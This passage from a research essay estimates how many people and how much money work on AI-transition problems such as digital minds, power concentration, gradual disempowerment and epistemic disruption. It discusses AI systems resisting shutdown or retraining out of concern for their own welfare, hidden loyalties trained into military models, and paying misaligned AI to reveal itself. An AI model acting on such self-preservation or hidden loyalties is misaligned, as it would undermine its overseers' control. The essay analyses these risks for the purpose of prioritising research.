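Another objection is that the work can wait. Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries, and an aligned superintelligence might settle the question quickly. Most digital minds would also be created after it arrived, so the best way to help them now would be to make sure that AI is aligned. Caviola and Saad's survey gives this view some support, since 89% of the experts thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, although some may have thought so only because they expected AGI very soon.

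The main reply is that people will make lasting decisions before they have such help. Companies are already choosing what their models should value and how the models should talk about their own experiences, and later models may inherit those choices. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. Birnbaum credits the philosopher Andreas Mogensen with a comparison to factory farming, which became entrenched before many people had thought about it. They might have rejected it if someone had proposed it all at once. People would also need some understanding of their own to judge whether to trust an AI's answer about AI consciousness.

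However, early norms may not last. Birnbaum suspects that people's attitudes to digital minds will change once AI takes their jobs, and that people often stop caring about others when doing so requires sacrifice.

The case for waiting is much stronger for the theory of consciousness than for law and company policy, where lawmakers and companies will make decisions before the theory is settled. The gap also seems largest in law and policy. In *Digital minds governance*, Caviola and Austin Smith write that the subject "barely exists as a field". They interviewed 29 experts between February and April 2026 to help get it started. A report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that AI welfare gets less attention in governance documents than any of the other 23 types of risk it examined. Funders have begun to respond. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026),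 Longview's programme officer for the subject reports more interest than the year before in how society should respond to AI that has, or seems to have, moral status.

### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks some of this work is harmful. In 2025 he urged developers not to build AI that seems conscious, and wrote that there was "zero evidence" of consciousness in today's systems. Robert Long, the director of Eleos, replied that the research Suleyman cited had also found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Both descriptions of the research are accurate, since Suleyman was writing about current systems and Long about future ones.

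Suleyman has since also argued that protecting model welfare is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026). This is plausible, since a system that cares about its own welfare has a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, and it can appeal to its users' sympathy.

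People who favour welfare research take a version of this risk seriously. Fenwick warns that decision-makers might drop safety measures that humanity needs if they wrongly came to believe that controlling AI harms it. Some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey saw a conflict between safety and welfare because monitoring and shutdown might harm a digital mind. Others expected the two aims to support each other, for instance because an AI that wants what its developers want needs less coercion. The survey found little agreement on which effect would be larger.

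Anthropic's experiment with emotions is the best evidence for the optimists, because the calmer model behaved better. Its researchers suggest that treating models as if they had feelings may make them safer, whether or not they do. But the experiment changed a model's internal state directly, so it didn't test what happens when developers teach a model that its welfare matters, which is what worries Suleyman. Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model, only one of them on material about its own welfare, and comparing how often each resists being shut down.

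Another reply is that if AI systems have interests, ignoring the subject would not remove the conflict. Fenwick suggests that it might then be wise to delay building them until people know how to do so safely for everyone. A delay would also suit people who worry about control, but it would be a far greater burden on AI companies than a welfare programme.

Suleyman's objection also applies to only part of the field. It concerns people who advise companies on what to teach their models, and measures such as letting a model end an abusive conversation. Longview has asked for research on whether such measures create unintended risks. Someone who studies how courts should treat AI, or surveys the public's beliefs about it, does not directly teach models anything. If Suleyman is right, a few of the 50 FTE are making AI more dangerous, and a count of people working on the problem should exclude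 them.

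## Counting the work on power concentration and gradual disempowerment

There is even less published evidence on how much work goes into these two problems than there is for digital minds. For AI-enabled power concentration, the evidence is essentially 80,000 Hours' remark that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on it, fewer of them full time. There seems to be no public headcount for gradual disempowerment. The two problems also overlap with each other and with alignment, so the totals depend heavily on how someone classifies the work.

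### What "a few dozen" rests on

The estimate comes from the December 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups* with two others. The estimate covers the people 80,000 Hours knew of, and there is no list that an outsider could check. A note in the profile names six organisations that have studied the problem or taken an interest in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. All six also do other work, which for Apollo and Redwood is mostly alignment, so adding up their staff would give a figure that is much too high.

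Hadshar knows this small field as an insider, much as Stone knows space governance. But the estimate probably misses some people outside it, because work on power concentration also draws on military law, public administration and economics. A lawyer who studies how armies should command autonomous weapons, for example, may never have met anyone at Forethought.

Converting "a few dozen" people into full-time equivalents (FTE) takes some guesswork, since the phrase could mean 24 people or 48. If a quarter of 24 people work on the problem full time and the rest give it a day a week, the total is about 10 FTE. If half of 48 people work on it full time and the rest half time, the total is 36.

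The field has probably grown since then. Until February 2026, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered people who wanted to start work on the problem contracts, seed funding and introductions to donors. Longview Philanthropy's larger *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* followed, and closed on 2 July. Longview expected most project grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year and to last 6 to 18 months. It also offered separate funding, typically for three months, to people moving into the field.

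Longview gave no total budget, and no list of awards seems to be public. Ten grants averaging $500,000 a year would pay for 25 people at $200,000 each. Some of that money would go to people who already work on the problem, and grants made this autumn may not have led to any hiring yet. Adding none of the 25 to the bottom of the earlier range and all of them to the top gives a new range of 10 to about 60 FTE. The best guess for late 2026 is perhaps 30.

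A researcher outside the AI companies costs $100,000 to $250,000 a year, so 30 people would cost $3–7.5 million. A reasonable central estimate is $5 million a year. That could be too low, since Forethought alone raised about $5 million in a year, though that money was for all its topics.

As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round on AI-driven power concentration, worth $4 million, though it said that more money was available privately. This was almost certainly the round described in the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for projects lasting up to three years and chose 13. Spread over three years, the full $4 million would be about $1.3 million a year.

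### What the people do

Some researchers study how a small group could take over a state. Coups have sometimes needed very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A small force can win if the rest of the army doesn't intervene, for instance because nobody is sure what is happening. They ask how someone could similarly take personal control of military AI. An official could have the systems trained to obey one person instead of the law, a developer could build in a hidden loyalty, or an attacker could hack many systems at once. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds a slower route, in which leaders already in office use AI surveillance and policing to suppress their opponents.

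Others develop technical checks against hidden loyalties. One idea on Longview's list is to compute a short code, called a hash, from a model's parameters and lodge it with an independent registry. The code will no longer match if anyone later changes the parameters, but it can't reveal a loyalty that the developer trained in beforehand. To find one, auditors need logs of the training data, or have to test the model in a great many situations and examine its internal workings. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect. Even good methods will fail if a company doesn't give its auditors enough access.

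Rules for armies and governments are a third kind of work. A military system might need separate approval from several people before it takes any extreme action, so that no single commander could order a coup. For civilian agencies, Longview suggests treating the logs of AI agents as official records, which courts and legislatures could then inspect. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed training AI systems to obey the law, which raises hard legal and technical questions. For example, an official might give an order that looks valid but that the system predicts a court would strike down. If the system refuses, it substitutes its own forecast for a judge's ruling, but if it obeys, the court may rule too late to prevent the harm.

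Economists and political scientists can study how automation weakens citizens' bargaining power. According to 80,000 Hours, about half of world GDP, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. People who earn that money can strike, resign or stop paying taxes, which governments have to take into account. Researchers try to work out how much of this bargaining power people would keep if AI did most of the work, and which taxes or institutions could replace it.

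### General work on concentrated power

Governments, courts, universities and campaign groups were trying to keep power from concentrating long before anyone worried about AGI. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why society shouldn't just do more of this. Hadshar replied that the existing work helps, but that most of the danger arises only once AI can automate a large part of the economy. Society would then need limits on the AI systems themselves, which competition law doesn't provide.

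In Hadshar's answer, how much adjacent work counts depends on the task. Hadshar doubts that anyone will train AI to follow the law or audit models for secret loyalties unless some people work specifically on power concentration, so adjacent work should count for almost nothing on those tasks. Rules on how governments deploy AI already get a lot of attention, so the people who write them should count for much more, even if few of them plan for the most extreme cases.

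Competition law falls in between. It barely applies to a head of state who commands an obedient army, and a merger review won't uncover a hidden loyalty. But 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented story in which two AI companies merge and end up with 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the proposal is quietly dropped. An official who stopped such a merger in real life would be doing some of the most useful work on power concentration, even if they had never thought about AGI, while another official in the same office might spend the year on supermarkets.

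Such a field would outweigh the focused work even if only a small share of it carried over. Suppose that competition authorities employ 2,000 people, a number invented for this example. If they spend 5% of their time on AI companies, and each of those hours is half as useful as an hour of focused work, they add 50 FTE. If they spend 1% of their time and each hour is a tenth as useful, they add two. They would match the 30 focused FTE if each person did the equivalent of about three days of focused work a year.

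McAleese's list has real counts for two groups much closer to the problem, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTE each. If half of their work bears on extreme concentration, they add 15 FTE, which is half as much again as the focused field. Anyone making a careful count should examine this adjacent work first, because it is large enough to affect the total and one person could read it.

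Funders draw the boundary in different places. The Future of Life Institute warned applicants against simply doubling down on existing ways of limiting power, yet the projects it funded range widely. Nine of the 13 show how much the definition matters. Four fit a strict one fairly well:

- an index of how AI helps governments become authoritarian
- forecasts of how one group's power could become permanent
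- a review of laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance
- reporting on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military

The other five less clearly count as focused. They cover lobbying by AI companies, payment for the owners of training data, safeguards for openly released models, defences against manipulation on social media, and guidance on weighing national security in competition cases about AI. All of these concern power in some way, but most would be worth doing even if no small group could ever take over. If all 13 grants were the same size and the remaining four projects split the same way, about $600,000 a year, less than half of the programme's money, would count as focused.

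Longview is stricter in one respect, since it asks for a tight focus on extreme power concentration and excludes general work on AI safety or existing inequality. But it says a defence need not be specific to AI, because many checks and balances work against any kind of power. A project to strengthen the watchdogs inside government agencies could therefore qualify if it were designed with much more capable AI in mind. Without that planning, it probably wouldn't.

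The same thing happens with software for citizens. The Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* supports people who build AI tools to strengthen democracy, and Longview wants tools that help citizens, judges and journalists to hold the powerful to account. One tool could suit both funders, and would count as adjacent work under Mozilla's grant and focused work under Longview's. (Tools that mainly protect what people believe are better counted under epistemic disruption.)

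A headcount also can't show whether some people's work offsets other people's. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but may make it easier for officials to do so. Hadshar pointed out that even audits for secret loyalties have this problem. A well-meaning company might hide a mechanism in its military systems so that it could switch them off if a government used them for a coup, and a good auditor would find it. Ten people who constrain companies and ten who constrain governments count as 20 FTE, but they reduce the total risk only if each group does more than move power from one side to the other.

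Because 80,000 Hours worries about such backfiring, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind in their current jobs instead of working on it directly. If officials and engineers take that advice, useful work will increase while the number of people focused on the risk stays the same.

### Gradual disempowerment, where nobody need seek power

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment could happen without plotters, through ordinary decisions that each look sensible. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* summarises the argument of the paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that gave the problem its name. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well today partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and voters. A company that hands decisions to AI gains an advantage, so its competitors copy it. If its board later tries to overrule the AI, the share price falls because the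 AI had the better strategy. Public services come to run on systems that officials no longer understand well enough to change. Failures can also spread, since an economy that no longer needs people can put pressure on the government that is supposed to protect them.

During gradual disempowerment, the AI systems may do exactly as they are told. The process may end with no human rulers, whereas extreme power concentration, as 80,000 Hours defines it, always leaves some people in charge.

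80,000 Hours lists four places to do relevant research: Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) group, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. It doesn't estimate how many people at any of them work on the problem, and at least the last three work mostly on other things.

Some of this work takes place at workshops. In July 2025 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, helped organise one on what a stable society could look like after AGI, and two more had followed by May 2026. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud hoped the first would make more people realise that there was "still basically no plan", but feared it would give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

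The projects that Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours in January 2026 are small. One group is trying to build an index of disempowerment but is struggling to find a statistic that would clearly rise or fall with it. For example, people who rely on AI advice might be gaining control over their lives or losing it. Duvenaud and a few others are training a language model only on text written before 1930, to see how well it predicts the headlines of 1940. If this works, researchers could use a present-day model to predict the effects of a policy that a government is considering.

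Duvenaud thinks this kind of work is even more underfunded, relative to its importance, than research on keeping control of AI, but also much harder to make progress on. He grants that it is less neglected in one sense, because hardly anyone opposes better institutions and many people already work on them. But few have tried to design institutions that use language models, or that would still serve people who had become economically useless. Duvenaud also complains that most economists assume machines will go on making human labour more valuable. On this view, a count of researchers should give little weight to an ordinary economist who studies automation, because that economist's research starts by assuming the problem won't arise.

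*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas by the consultancy Arb Research, comes closest to a count. It lists Kulveit's paper under an agenda called "Aligned to who?", which aims to make AI respect the variety of human values, and estimates that 5–15 full-time equivalents (FTE) work on that agenda. It estimates another 5–10 FTE for a related agenda, which includes Kulveit and ACS and aims to align institutions and markets as well as individual AI systems.

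The two agendas together have 10–25 FTE, but much of this work has little to do with disempowerment. The first agenda's nine outputs include Kulveit's paper, but also a dataset of people's differing preferences and a paper on political neutrality. Arb spent only about two hours on each agenda, and a review of technical work will miss most economists and political scientists. Allowing for errors in both directions, 5–20 FTE seems plausible for gradual disempowerment, with 10 as a central guess. At the same cost per person as before, 10 people would need about $2 million a year.

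### One problem, two problems or a part of alignment

Hadshar treats power concentration and gradual disempowerment as largely the same problem. The forces that could take power from everyone could also take it from all but a few people. Researchers on gradual disempowerment have told Hadshar that it is arbitrary to separate outcomes by whether humans or AIs end up in control. Hadshar mostly agrees, and keeps the distinction only because it makes a very large subject easier to analyse. Some funding also covers both problems. In its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, the Foresight Institute asks how people can stay in control as they delegate more to AI, and how to avoid handing all power to one model, company or government.

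Power concentration and gradual disempowerment can be treated as two problems because some remedies would help with only one of them. Auditing AI systems for secret loyalties would help against a coup, but would do nothing about a society that drifts into dependence on AI systems without secret loyalties. Other remedies would help with both problems, such as openness about what AI companies are doing, better data, and tools that help people reason. Someone deciding what to work on needs to know how many people are working on each kind of remedy.

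People who classify disempowerment as an alignment problem extend the term "alignment" from single AI systems to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues call one of their remedies "ecosystem alignment", and Duvenaud speaks of aligning civilisation. The career structure also encourages this classification. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions which attend only to visible crises will gradually exclude people from decisions about resources. Sahoo wrote the paper as a fellow of a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, so a count by programme would record one more alignment trainee. But Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its developers intended, so it belongs with the problems that technical alignment leaves open.

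The central guesses of 30 FTE on power concentration and 10 on disempowerment show how much the choice matters. Suppose that five FTE work on both, which makes 35 in all, and that 10 of the 30 work on technical checks such as audits for hidden loyalties. The five and the 10 on technical checks are invented numbers.

| How the work is filed | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Both, without double counting | Moved to alignment |
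|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two problems, shared work counted in full for each | 30 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| One problem | – | – | 35 | 0 |
| Disempowerment under alignment, shared work counted in both places | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Disempowerment and technical checks under alignment | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The total for these problems is 43% lower in the bottom row than in the top row, only because some people are classified differently. Reclassifying them adds only 2% to the 1,000 people in technical alignment. Treating power concentration and gradual disempowerment as one problem doesn't change the total, but it hides the fact that only about 10 of the 35 people work on gradual disempowerment, in which nobody sets out to seize power.

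Researchers may also choose labels that match the available funding. An economist who studies what happens to democracy when tax revenue comes from AI companies could describe the project as work on power concentration or on gradual disempowerment. Longview's call is about power concentration and lists political economy among its twelve areas, so the economist has a good reason to choose that label. If the count for power concentration rises next year, the increase might partly reflect relabeling rather than additional work.

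Work on AI that follows the law can be counted under both power concentration and alignment. Longview lists it as a defence against power concentration, while Arb includes the main paper on it in another alignment agenda, on fitting AI to the social contract, with an estimated 5–10 FTE. Combining a power concentration headcount based on grants like Longview's with an alignment headcount based on a survey like Arb's will count some people twice. If each counter instead assumes that the other has included these people, both totals will omit them, and the count for a field of about 30 FTE could be too low by up to a third.

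## Counting the work on epistemic disruption and on problems with no published count

Misinformation is a large academic subject, with 3,380 papers published in 2023 that mention the word in their titles, abstracts or other catalogue entries. But while writing 80,000 Hours' profile of power concentration, Hadshar searched for work on how AI could erode most people's ability to understand events and act together, and found "surprisingly little analysis" of how this might happen or how to stop it. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar hopes to have missed the good work, but thinks it more likely that not much exists.

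A count of the people working on epistemic disruption can be in the tens or above a thousand, depending on how much misinformation research it includes.

### The size of misinformation research

The figure of 3,380 comes from Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), who searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for *False memories to fake news*. They found only 118 such papers for 2011, and 13,339 in total from 2011 to 2023.

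Many of these papers aren't about misinformation. When the researchers grouped papers by shared authors, 6,797 (51%) were each alone in their group. Many of those use the word only in passing, like a review of heart disease prevention with one sentence complaining about misinformation. Other papers belong to an older line of memory research, which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus made famous, on how a misleading question can change what a witness remembers. For example, a witness who saw a stop sign may remember a yield sign.

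Dropping half of the 2023 papers leaves about 1,700. If each takes six months to a year of work in total across its authors, the field has roughly 850–1,700 FTE. Both the share dropped and the time per paper are assumptions. A paper that stands alone may still be about misinformation, and the search missed papers that use only the terms "disinformation" or "fake news".

Funding figures vary even more. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* counts 419 grants mentioning misinformation or disinformation that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded from 2015 to 2024, up from 50 in the previous decade. Indicator also found 136 grants, worth $93.9 million in total or about $690,000 each on average, that cuts in April 2025 might have affected. At that average, the 419 grants would be worth about $29 million a year.

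liber-net's *How the U.S. government built the anti-disinformation field* reports a far larger total of $1.5 billion. liber-net campaigns against what it calls the "Censorship-Industrial Complex", and its database covers almost 900 federal awards from 2010 to 2025. A single Pentagon contract with the military contractor Peraton accounts for $979 million, and the rest comes to about $33 million a year. liber-net counts the full value of an award even when only part of it concerns misinformation, but leaves out awards it considers innocuous, such as a grant to study false claims about nicotine in e-cigarettes. Kaminsky and Rowley (2025) reported more than $1.4 billion in The Free Press, but they used liber-net's data, so their figure doesn't independently confirm liber-net's total.

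Most of these figures are from before the cuts. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would stop supporting research to combat misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' free speech. Indicator confirmed that at least 25 grants had ended. Researchers had already spent most of the money, leaving about $7.5 million. Only a fifth of the researchers Indicator contacted had replied, so it multiplied that amount by four or five and estimated the total loss at around $30 million, about a year's worth of NSF grants in the field. That may be too high, because people who had lost a grant had more reason to reply.

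Other reports counted different sets of grants. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) mentions nearly two dozen cancelled projects on disinformation, election security and a few other security topics. By mid-May, the NSF had cancelled scores of grants on online content and the National Institutes of Health had cancelled at least a dozen, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025). The Pentagon had also slashed its Minerva programme for social science. The American part of the field is probably smaller now than the 2023 papers suggest.

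### How much of this work is about AI

Some of the cancelled research concerned AI. A team at the Rochester Institute of Technology wanted to build a tool to detect AI-generated videos and photos, and at least two of the 25 grants that Indicator confirmed (8%) were for ways to authenticate images and videos. If 8% of the NSF's $29 million a year went to such work, it would pay for about a dozen people at $200,000 each. Other funders and countries add to this number and the cuts reduce it, so 5–25 FTE is a plausible range.

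Even these people may not be working on what worries Hadshar. Misinformation research mostly studies false statements that people share on social media. A detector can catch a fake video, but an AI adviser could mislead people in private conversations that no fact-checker sees, using only true statements chosen to suit whoever controls it.

Some of this work would still help. Psychologists have tested "inoculation", preparing people for misleading claims before they meet them, and this might also work against a persuasive chatbot. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also describe a dispute over what to correct. One group of psychologists argued that corrections work only if they don't directly challenge people's worldviews. Two critics replied that the problem is bigger than people believing some of the false claims they encounter. If AI slowly changes how its users see the world, the critics' point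 matters more.

The work closest to the problem consists of experiments that measure how much talking to an AI changes people's beliefs. The Scopus data can't be used to count these experiments, because the data end in 2023 and include only papers that mention misinformation. The range of 5–40 FTE is a guess, which assumes that 5 to 20 research teams each put one or two FTE into such experiments. A search of recent papers could produce a better estimate fairly quickly.

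### Tools that improve judgement

Other work aims to build AI that helps people reason, predict and cooperate. MacAskill's menu of causes lists this separately from the defensive task of resisting AI persuasion. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) describes two kinds of tool. Epistemic tools, such as fact-checkers and forecasting systems, help people find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. One might simulate thousands of hours of negotiation to find a deal both sides would accept, and another might check whether each side is complying.

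Qureshi, writing for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, knew of "only a handful of projects" building such tools and hoped that perhaps a few hundred more people would join. If a handful means five to ten projects with three to five people each, the total is 15–50 FTE.

The known groups' total staff falls within that range. McAleese's staff list gives 16 FTE to the AI Objectives Institute and five to the Cosmos Institute. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks in 2025. Its fellows were trainees, so this count excludes them, and ten of them would have added only about two FTE over the year. But several of their projects have continued, in some cases with the foundation's support, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter. If three to eight projects continued with two people each, the known total is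 27–37 FTE.

| Work on epistemic disruption | FTE | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for reasoning and cooperation | 15–50 | Five to ten projects with three to five people each |
| Authentication of images and video | 5–25 | 8% of NSF grants in the field, adjusted for other funders and the cuts |
| Experiments on AI persuasion | 5–40 | 5–20 teams with one or two FTE each |
| **Narrow count** | **25–115** | |
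| Other misinformation research | 850–1,700 | Half the 2023 papers, at 6–12 months of work each |
| **Broad count** | **about 900–1,800** | |

A central guess for the narrow count is 60 FTE, which would cost around $10 million a year at the salaries used for the other small fields. The misinformation researchers would add another 60 FTE if each did the equivalent of ten days of focused work a year. That seems possible for those who study persuasion but unlikely for those who study witnesses' memories.

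### Whether commercial work makes the tools less neglected

The table leaves out companies that build forecasting or research tools for profit. If those companies will build the tools anyway, people who want to do good could work on something else. Qureshi accepts part of this objection but thinks two kinds of opportunity remain.

One way to help is to make a tool available sooner. Scientists had the basic technology for mRNA vaccines in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Suppose a company would release a good tool for verifying international agreements in 2030, and a non-profit could release one in 2029. The non-profit's work would then add one year of use. That year could include the only months in which the tool still mattered if AGI arrived halfway through 2029, but the head start would probably matter much less if AGI arrived in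 2040.

The other opportunity is to build what customers won't pay for. Traders will pay for better forecasts of prices. There is much less money in predicting the effects of a policy or helping people reason about ethics.

Commercial work therefore reduces neglectedness, but only for the tasks that companies do. Leaving out an engineer because the employer wants a profit would be the same mistake as counting space lawyers by motive. Including everyone who makes AI models more accurate would be just as misleading, because the total would include much of the AI industry. A better count would go task by task, and would probably show many people working on financial forecasting and very few on verifying treaties.

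Tools can also fail to reach the people who need them. Qureshi expects the most powerful groups to get the best tools first, and warns that a group with much better forecasting or negotiation tools could use them to gain power illegitimately. The work of making tools widely available may therefore remain neglected even after companies have built them. Some commercial work could also add to the danger, because research on forecasting may make AI systems better at planning, and Qureshi considers fact-checkers a safer choice.

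Companies have been less dependable in supporting defensive work. Myers reports that Facebook and Twitter used to support research on harmful content but have backed away from moderating what their users see. One researcher told Indicator that technology companies could afford to study how AI impersonation affects consumers but hadn't done so. A bank has an obvious reason to pay for protection against fake voices, but it is harder to think of a customer who would pay to protect a whole electorate's judgement.

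### AI character

AI character means how an AI system behaves when its instructions leave room for choice. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a range from an AI that does whatever its user wants, like a hammer, to one with goals entirely its own, which helps only if it is paid or feels like it. Present systems are somewhere in between, since they refuse some requests.

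MacAskill wants developers to go somewhat further and give AI broadly shared, prosocial aims, so that it might prompt users to consider how a plan affects other people. Wiblin objected that many people would find this creepy, especially if the developers had very different values from theirs. MacAskill replied that AI shouldn't promote a particular moral view. But hiring more staff would not resolve Wiblin's objection if they all shared the same outlook.

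The evidence on staff is thin. Wiblin and MacAskill agree that only a handful of people decide these matters, even at the leading companies. According to the episode's summary, most companies don't have enough people on the subject, and Google DeepMind reportedly has no dedicated team. They recorded the interview in February 2026, before DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin to work on related questions. If a handful means five people at each of three or four companies, the total is 15–20 FTE, but this rests on an assumed meaning of "handful" because the interview gives no team sizes or budgets.

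Companies' work on the specifications that set out a model's character is hard to assign to one category, because a single team might decide how formal a chatbot sounds, whether it flatters its users, what it says about its own feelings and whether it would help an official to ignore a court. The first decision is ordinary product design, while the others bear on epistemic disruption, digital minds and power concentration respectively. Some grants are also hard to categorize. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists a $50,000 grant for David Rozado, who measures political bias in language models. It could go in either of two rows, because his work helps to protect public knowledge and also tests a model's character.

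One workable rule is to count people under AI character for the time they spend deciding how a model should behave, and under alignment for the time they spend making it comply. Even then, much of the time counted under AI character goes to behavior that customers notice. A company loses users if its model is rude, but it has less commercial reason to work out what the model should do in a constitutional crisis, which may never happen and which customers are unlikely to test. MacAskill's case rests partly on such rare situations, so only a few of the 15–20 FTE could be going to the part that matters most for the AGI transition.

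### Rights for AI systems

Some researchers study whether AI systems can be harmed, and others study whether they should have legal and economic rights, such as being able to own money, make contracts or go to court. These rights could matter even if no AI feels anything, because contracts might make a misaligned system less dangerous.

MacAskill suggests training AI systems to be averse to risk, and paying them to reveal that they are misaligned. An AI with a 50% chance of seizing the whole world economy, which he values at $1 quadrillion for illustration, would turn down any offer below $500 trillion if it valued every dollar equally. An AI that disliked risk, as people do, might accept a much smaller guaranteed sum. But an AI can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. Possible remedies include independent non-profits that hold companies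 to their promises, and a phrase that companies commit never to use deceptively.

The interview gives no headcount or budget for AI rights alone. According to its summary, "almost no one" takes AI rights and welfare seriously now, but that isn't a count for rights because it includes welfare, and digital minds already has about 50 FTE. Some of those 50 study legal status, so a separate row for rights would count them twice. If a tenth of the digital minds field worked on rights, that would be five FTE, but the tenth is invented. People who design deals with misaligned AI could also count as working on AI safety.

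### Risks of vast suffering

In an older list of possible causes, 80,000 Hours wrote that research on preventing s-risks might be "particularly neglected", but gave no number of people or dollars. 80,000 Hours has since written that "the number is in the tens" for many risks, without saying whether s-risks are among them.

McAleese lists five FTE at the Center on Long-Term Risk. At $100,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost about $0.5–1.25 million a year. This count covers only one organisation, not the whole field, and some of the center's work overlaps with alignment.

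Much of the relevant work could fall under other headings. The older 80,000 Hours list includes research by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on keeping sadistic or psychopathic people out of power. That research might prevent enormous suffering, but a funder could just as well classify it as work on power concentration. Someone who studies how to prevent the mistreatment of billions of digital minds would usually appear under digital minds. Anyone counting carefully would have to ask researchers which outcomes they are trying to prevent, because their research topics don't show this.

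### Societal resilience as the neglected defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different answer to what is neglected. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research non-profit called STABL, they say they want a broad set of defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar idea more exactly. Adaptation means reducing the harm society suffers from an AI capability once a given number of people have it. Without controlling who builds the AI, society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, a law could deter people from faking recordings of election candidates, newsrooms could learn to check for fakes, and officials could have a procedure for correcting the record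 before the vote.

MacAskill sorts the work by problem, while Kapoor and colleagues sort it by type of defence. Both cover epistemic disruption, the preservation of democracy and gradual disempowerment. But Kapoor and colleagues' category of resilience also includes preparing for ordinary cyberattacks and job losses, and it has no obvious place for rights for AI systems or the settlement of other stars, which are on MacAskill's list.

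They also disagree about speed. All of them think institutions change slowly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI could overtake institutions, while Kapoor and colleagues expect slow institutions to hold back AI's effects. A new drug would still need clinical trials, for instance, however quickly AI discovered it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, courts, regulators and schools have more time to adapt, and a count should give their staff more weight. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, much of that work may come too late.

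Kapoor and colleagues don't give a headcount or a budget for resilience, and they have just founded an organisation to work on it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly says that only a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable goes to preparing institutions for it. But almost anything, including alignment, looks neglected compared with that spending.

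The most relevant sum is the more than $130 million that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising for "AI resilience". It is many times the yearly cost of the whole digital minds field, but it also covers biosecurity and the safety of AI models, so the count depends heavily on the definition. Some resilience work is also already included in the AI safety total. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a Societal Resilience Team that monitors how people use advanced AI and develops measures for governments, regulators and communities. The description gives no staff number, and McAleese's list counts the whole institute under technical safety.

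## Comparing the counts and estimating marginal value

About 1,000 people work on technical alignment, while no other transition problem with a usable count has more than about 60 people focused on it. The table lists the ranges, with central guesses in brackets.

| Problem | Focused FTE | Adjacent work | Money a year | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | 500–1,500 (1,000) | Academic machine learning, uncounted | $300 million–1.3 billion | Late 2026, projected from a September 2025 list | Fair: public list, guessed team sizes |
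| Digital minds | 25–72 (50) | Consciousness science and philosophy, uncounted | $3.5–21 million | Late 2026 | Fair: known organisations, but a third of the total is a guess |
| AI-enabled power concentration | 10–60 (30) | 30 FTE at two institutes; competition authorities uncounted | About $5 million | Late 2026, from a December 2025 estimate | Weak: one insider's "few dozen" |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5–20 (10) | Economics of automation, uncounted | About $2 million | 2025 | Very weak: adapted from a survey of broader agendas |
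| Epistemic disruption | 25–115 (60) | 850–1,700 FTE in misinformation research | About $10 million | 2023–2025 | Weak: mostly assumed team sizes |
| Space governance | 3 | 400–500 people | Probably under $1 million | December 2025; adjacent count older | Fair: one insider's private lists |

AI character, AI rights and s-risks are missing because their counts are too thin to compare.

The alignment figure is probable spending in 2026, not the larger sum that funders promised. The spending figures for the small fields are mostly calculated from their headcounts, so the money and headcount columns are not independent evidence.

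### How large the gaps are

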